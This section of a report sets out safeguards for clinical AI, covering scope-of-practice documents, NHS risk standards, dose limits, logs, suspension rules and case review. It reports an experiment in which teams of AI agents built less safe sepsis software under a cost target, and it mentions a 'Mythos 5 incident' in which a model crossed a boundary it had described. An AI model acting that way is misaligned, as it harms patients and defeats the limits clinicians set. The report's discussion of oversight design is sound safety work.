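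The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which remains a matter for each country's own law. *Liability in AI driven healthcare* (Comité de Bioética de España, 2026), a joint opinion by the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian bioethics committees, warns that the EU's overlapping rules on data, devices and AI risk leaving gaps in enforcement and liability. Because hospitals keep ventilators for many years, two sedated patients in neighbouring beds could also have different rights against the same manufacturer, depending on when it put each machine on the market.

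## What safeguards can a hospital or care home put in place?

Liability rules mostly take effect after a patient has come to harm. A hospital or care home can act earlier by limiting what an AI system may do, and can review the system's work without waiting for a complaint. Researchers have tested few of these controls on patients.

| Control | When | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope of practice and safety case | Before use | Proposed only |
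| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Before use and after changes | Official NHS standards |
| Named clinical owner | Throughout | Expert opinion, and a related experiment on AI agents |
| Limits on doses and settings | During use | Randomised trials of devices with limits, but not of the limits themselves |
| Clinicians record their own view first | During use | Part of two experiments that did not test its effect |
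| Second opinion before an irreversible step | During use | Professional and legal consensus |
| Records that staff can reconstruct | During use | Software tests on scripted cases |
| Rules for suspending the system | During use | Proposed only |
| Review that needs no complaint | Afterwards | Established in patient safety, proposed for AI |

### A written scope of practice

A newly qualified nurse may give some drugs alone, some only after a colleague has checked them, and some not at all. Liu and Liu propose a similar document for AI, an automation scope of practice, which records what a system may do and under what conditions. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe how to write one:

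1. Divide the work into separate tasks, such as summarising notes or reviewing medication.
2. Give each task a provisional level of authority, based on its risk, its urgency, how easily staff can check the result, and how much it depends on a doctor's judgement.
3. Tighten that level if a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, if the evidence is uncertain, or if the system may be biased against some patients.
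4. Name who may act on the output, who must approve it, and when a second person must review it.

In their examples, AI may draft a note for a clinician to check, or send monitoring reminders under fixed rules. Doctors make the final diagnosis, set chemotherapy doses and make any decision to withhold urgent care. A task moves to a stricter level when the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete.

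An entry for the sedation function in the invented case might allow the system to prepare orders for one named drug in adults on a ventilator, with each order changing the rate by no more than 10%. It would also name the software version and the doctors who can approve the orders.

The entry should describe the permission in words, because the same label can mean different things. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) uses levels A0 to A4, as Liu and Liu do, but it requires a named person's approval at A3 and not at A2. Liu and Liu's scale requires it at A2 and not at A3. A care home that copied "A3" from one document to the other could remove the approval step by accident.

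### A safety case for each permission

An autonomy safety case links each permission to local evidence and to the risks that remain. If a system is permitted to prepare sedative orders, the claim might be that its doses keep patients at their target level of sedation without causing more low blood pressure than usual care, and the evidence might come from a silent trial on the same unit. If that trial included no patients with severe liver disease, the permission should exclude them.

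A supplier's headline figures are a poor guide to the quality of care, because an AI agent can complete a task and still send the patient to the wrong place. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark on which AI agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% for triage quality.

Liu and Liu want developers to supply evidence about each model and version, but the health system to own the safety case. Whether staff can catch a mistake in time depends on local staffing and equipment. If a system prepares more orders than the night doctor can review, Liu and Liu would reduce its authority or add supervision rather than silence the alarms.

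The American Medical Association's framework for AI agents similarly requires evidence before AI is given clinical authority (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). The National Commission's staged authorisation rests on the same idea. None of these proposals has yet been shown to improve outcomes for patients.

### The NHS clinical risk standards

England has official standards for part of this work. Under DCB0129, manufacturers of health IT systems must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the organisations that use these systems, including NHS trusts and social care providers, must then assess the risks of using them in their own setting. The current versions are DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both published in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

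Health and care bodies must by law "have regard to" the present versions of the standards, which means they must take them seriously but have some room to depart from them for good reason. This duty is slightly weaker than NHS England's description of the standards as mandatory, and than its guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, which calls them legally required. Parliament has since changed the underlying duty to one of compliance and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use those powers.

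The standards also predate most clinical AI. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants named AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

Until a revision appears, a hospital can add the missing hazards to its own risk assessments. An assessment for ordinary record software might list a screen that shows the wrong patient's results. The assessment for the recovery estimate should also cover the risk that a plausible forecast leads staff to withdraw treatment and then appears correct because the patient dies.

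### A named clinical owner

Many policies require a "human in the loop", a phrase that the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls "widely endorsed but poorly defined". A hospital or care home can make this requirement more definite by naming an owner for each system in each unit. The owner is a senior doctor or nurse who answers for how that unit uses the system, while the clinical safety officer looks after the safety of IT systems across the organisation. The owner needs the authority to switch the system off, time to review its work, and a deputy at night.

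The owner can share the work with others. Medda and Gong separate the person who approves an action from those responsible for the service's response times, the model's validation and the quality of the data. In a small care home, one manager might hold several of these roles. The home should still record who holds them on each shift, because staff may not feel obliged to answer an alert sent to "the team".

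### A safety lead among AI agents

The same problem can arise inside a system of several AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. One agent in the team acted as project manager and gave each of the other eight a part of the program to write.

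The task deliberately gave the software two conflicting targets, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit.

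Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically explained most of the gap.

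Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most consistent improvement came when the project manager wrote a safety document for the whole system and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Across the five models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone 15.

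The experiment used synthetic records and only Anthropic's models, and the agents were writing software, not managing patients' care. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, and the combination closed only part of the gap for one model. The results still give a hospital good reason to ask a supplier which agent checks the combined plan and whether that agent can block an unsafe one, but they do not support replacing the human owner with an AI safety lead.

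### Checking what a language model writes

The IMPACT framework is an intensive-care checklist for evaluating language models that summarise or advise. Yeh, Shih and colleagues developed it in consultation with 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions, 42 of whom voted (*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, 2026). It has 21 items in six domains: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. A reviewer checks, for example, whether an answer is accurate, indicates any uncertainty and puts urgent actions first.

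At least 70% of the voters rated each of the 21 items as necessary. This shows that specialists agree on what a good answer contains, but Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to patients' outcomes. Twenty-five of the 42 voters were from Taiwan, and no patients or carers took part. The framework also judges only the text, so a system that carries out orders dangerously could still score well.

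The item "Alternative options" received 64% support, below the threshold, and the steering committee removed it because it overlapped with other items. This omission matters for patients who cannot speak, because a sedated patient cannot ask about dialysis if a model leaves it off a list of treatments. A hospital using IMPACT could restore the item. The panel kept "Patient-centred care", but with some of the lowest agreement among the retained items.

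### Limits on doses and rates of change

A hospital that limits each change a system can make to a dose also needs to set a maximum dose and a maximum total change allowed before a clinician examines the patient again. Without these limits, a system that may raise a sedative by 10% every hour could more than double the dose overnight with eight increases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14).

Liu and Liu recommend enforcing such limits in separate software that checks each action and that the AI cannot alter. This is a sensible precaution given the Mythos 5 incident, in which a model could describe a boundary correctly and then cross it.

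The closed-loop trials come closest to testing device limits in patients, but they compared whole devices with usual care, so they cannot show how much the limits contributed. In the oxygen trial, one patient had a nosebleed while receiving no more than the device's 15-litre maximum. The device also needed a rule for poor sensor signals, such as keeping the last safe setting and calling a nurse.

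### Judgement first, and a second opinion

Clinicians can protect their own judgement by recording it before they see the AI's. The consultant would examine the patient, write down an estimate of her chance of recovery and the reasons for it, and only then open the system's forecast. Doctors in Festor and colleagues' study also chose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, and some still moved towards unsafe advice. Because every doctor followed the same order, the study cannot show whether deciding first reduced the AI's influence. Recording both answers does let a reviewer see that influence by comparing them.

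The record should contain something specific to the patient. Pan and colleagues suggest forms that discourage stock phrases, and want hospitals to monitor how often staff override or bypass the system. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft Utah law would similarly count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it.

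A second doctor should give an opinion before staff take a step they cannot undo, such as withdrawing life support. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues more generally that oversight matters most before such steps and does little as a nominal final check. The second doctor should reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's figure or the first doctor's view. There may be no time for this in an emergency, so the scope of practice should state which urgent treatments can go ahead without a second opinion.

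### Records that staff can reconstruct

A log should record enough for someone who was not there to work out what happened: what data the system read, which version ran, what it recommended, who approved the action, what staff did and how the patient responded. Clinicians want some of this information at the bedside too. A nurse quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed automatic coordination but would still want to know what the system had done.

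Medda and Gong built this kind of record into a design for dementia care at home. In their example, a medication device has no record of a scheduled dose. The patient may have taken the tablet elsewhere or the device may have failed, so the system does not treat the dose as missed. It checks the care plan, sends a reminder if the plan allows one, and otherwise asks a named person to follow up. The task stays open until somebody resolves it or accepts responsibility for it. The system is not allowed to change the medicine.

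Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted cases, including a patient who had withdrawn consent to family contact, a patient with no family carer, and a night when every service was unavailable. It handled all 18 as specified and took no forbidden actions. Of two much simpler programs, one passed two cases and the other passed one. When Medda and Gong removed the part that remembers unfinished tasks, the design lost all six tasks it should have kept open. Removing the part that checks permissions led to five forbidden actions.

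These results show that the software follows its own rules. The tests used simulated tools and no patient data, and the researchers supplied the proposed actions, so the tests did not measure whether a language model would interpret events correctly. The researchers also wrote both the requirements and the cases. They cite research in which case management, where people coordinate care, did not reduce hospital admissions for people with dementia, so better coordination by AI may not reduce them either. A care home could reasonably use the 18 cases as questions for a supplier, but not as proof that residents would be safer.

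### When to reduce or suspend the system's authority

A permission given to an AI system may become unsafe within hours. Liu and Liu suggest monitoring three things that determine whether staff can still correct a mistake: the patient's physical reserve, the availability of people and equipment, and the reliability of the information. A good score on one should not offset a dangerous gap in another. For example, a stable patient is still at risk if the only doctor is in theatre and the blood pressure reading is wrong.

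When one of these falls below an agreed level, the system should lose authority automatically, while there is still time to act. It might only recommend treatment changes instead of making them, or it might stop altogether. Monitoring and alarms should continue. Suspending the system must not stop the treatment, so a ventilator should return to a conventional mode that staff know how to run.

The handover is complete only when a clinician understands the situation and accepts responsibility, not when someone acknowledges an alarm. Liu and Liu would also prevent the system from resuming control until a person restores its authority for a stated purpose and period, even if the readings have returned to normal. They propose testing these rules by interrupting the system at random and measuring how quickly clinicians can take over. Nobody has yet shown that the rules prevent more harm than existing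 safeguards.

### Telling families and involving advocates

Pan and colleagues suggest telling patients four things when AI contributes to an important decision: that it helped with the analysis, that a doctor reviewed the result, that uncertainty remains, and that they can ask questions or, where the law allows, decline. When a patient lacks capacity, staff can give this information to the people they are already consulting. A consultant might tell the patient's son, "A computer program also estimated your mother's chances. I made my own assessment first, and I'll explain where we differed." Staff should also tell the patient if she regains capacity.

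Advocates are entitled to examine relevant records, but a raw software log will not help most of them. The hospital could prepare a one-page summary for each major decision, giving the system's output, the staff's view, any missing data and any treatments the system did not list. An advocate who sees that a forecast relied on an examination under sedation can ask for another examination.

Staff also need a routine for reassessing patients whose capacity may return. When they check each day whether to lighten a patient's sedation, they can also assess whether she is able to take part in any decisions.

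### Review without a complaint

Ordinary incident reporting still matters, and staff should be able to report that an AI system influenced an event without proving that the system caused it. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, calls for easy ways for patients and professionals to raise concerns. It is also investigating AI transcription in hospitals. But somebody has to notice a problem before it can be reported, and a sedated patient may have nobody who does.

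The hospital should therefore review some cases whether or not anyone objects, including every withdrawal of life support in which staff saw an AI forecast, every suspension of a system, and a random sample of uneventful cases. Liu and Liu add that a hospital should decide in advance which patterns will lead it to restrict a system during an investigation, without waiting for proof of cause.

Patients with no relatives need a separate review, because a random sample will contain too few of them. If a unit admits 1,000 patients a year and 100 have no relatives, a 5% sample would include only about five of them. Reviewing all 100 would mean about two cases a week. Reviewers should compare this group's doses, time on the ventilator and rate of treatment withdrawal with those of similar patients who have visitors.

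### What the safeguards cost

Some safeguards take far more staff time than others. A consultant who spends five minutes recording an independent estimate for each of 200 patients a year needs about 17 hours. Reviewing 60 prepared orders a night, at three minutes each, takes nearly 1,100 hours a year. A unit with limited time will probably gain more by protecting a few irreversible decisions than by asking a doctor to approve every small change.

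*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest, which could reduce review time. Like Price's long-term proposal, this is better suited to narrow tasks where mistakes can be quickly reversed than to decisions about life support.

Too many rules can also make care less safe. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a qualitative study of critical care, warns that rigid AI-driven procedures could make it harder for staff to respond quickly when a patient's condition changes. Frequent warnings can have a similar effect if staff learn to dismiss them.

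Delaying a system that works can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose an alert would prevent one death in every 500 admissions. A unit with 1,000 admissions a year that spent six months testing the alert before using it would have one death that the alert could have prevented. If the alert caused deaths at the same rate, the same delay would prevent one death. A hospital should therefore test for longest where serious harm is plausible and hard to reverse, and should compare a system's errors with those of usual care, not with perfection. Liu and Liu note that in places with few clinicians, restricting a system may leave patients with no timely care.

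### A plan for the invented case

The table applies these controls to the 71-year-old woman. The numbers are illustrations, and the unit's own clinicians would have to set them.

| Function | Level | Main conditions | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator settings | A3 | The consultant renews the limits every 24 hours | Stop if the sensor fails, a blood test contradicts it, or oxygen stays at its upper limit for 15 minutes. Staff switch to a conventional mode. |
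| Sedative doses | A2 | A doctor approves each order. No change exceeds 10%, or 30% in total between bedside reviews | Drop to A1 if she is too deeply sedated at two checks in a row, or if the system prepares an order above a limit. |
| Doses of the blood pressure drug | A1 | The doctor records a planned dose before seeing the recommendation, then writes the order | Hide the recommendations if the pressure reading is unreliable or staff suspect bleeding. |
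| Record summary | A0 | Staff check allergies, refusals and recorded wishes in the original notes | Withdraw the summary if it omits or invents any of these. |
| Recovery estimate | Hidden during a silent trial, then A0 | Two doctors record their opinions before either sees it | Hide it if sedation could affect the examination, or if withdrawals of treatment rise without explanation after staff start seeing it. |

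The ventilator function keeps the most authority because trials support this kind of control and staff can quickly reverse a bad setting. The blood pressure function drops one level, to A1, because a wrong dose can do harm within minutes and the evidence for learned dosing rules comes from old records. At A1 a doctor has to write the order, which makes them less likely to approve a dose without thinking. Staff can still change the dose immediately without the system.

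The recovery estimate cannot change any treatment itself, but it has the strictest conditions. After the silent trial, the unit should display it only if the evidence includes enough patients who stayed on treatment despite a poor forecast.

Suppose the sensor on a ventilated patient's finger slips at 2 a.m. The ventilator is no longer permitted to run automatically, and an alarm sounds in her room and at the nurses' station. A nurse switches to a conventional mode and replaces the sensor. The reading returns to normal, but automatic control stays off until a doctor has checked her, recorded the cause and restored it. Staff tell her son that afternoon what happened. If she had no son, the unit would still review the night's record, and her advocate would receive the same account.
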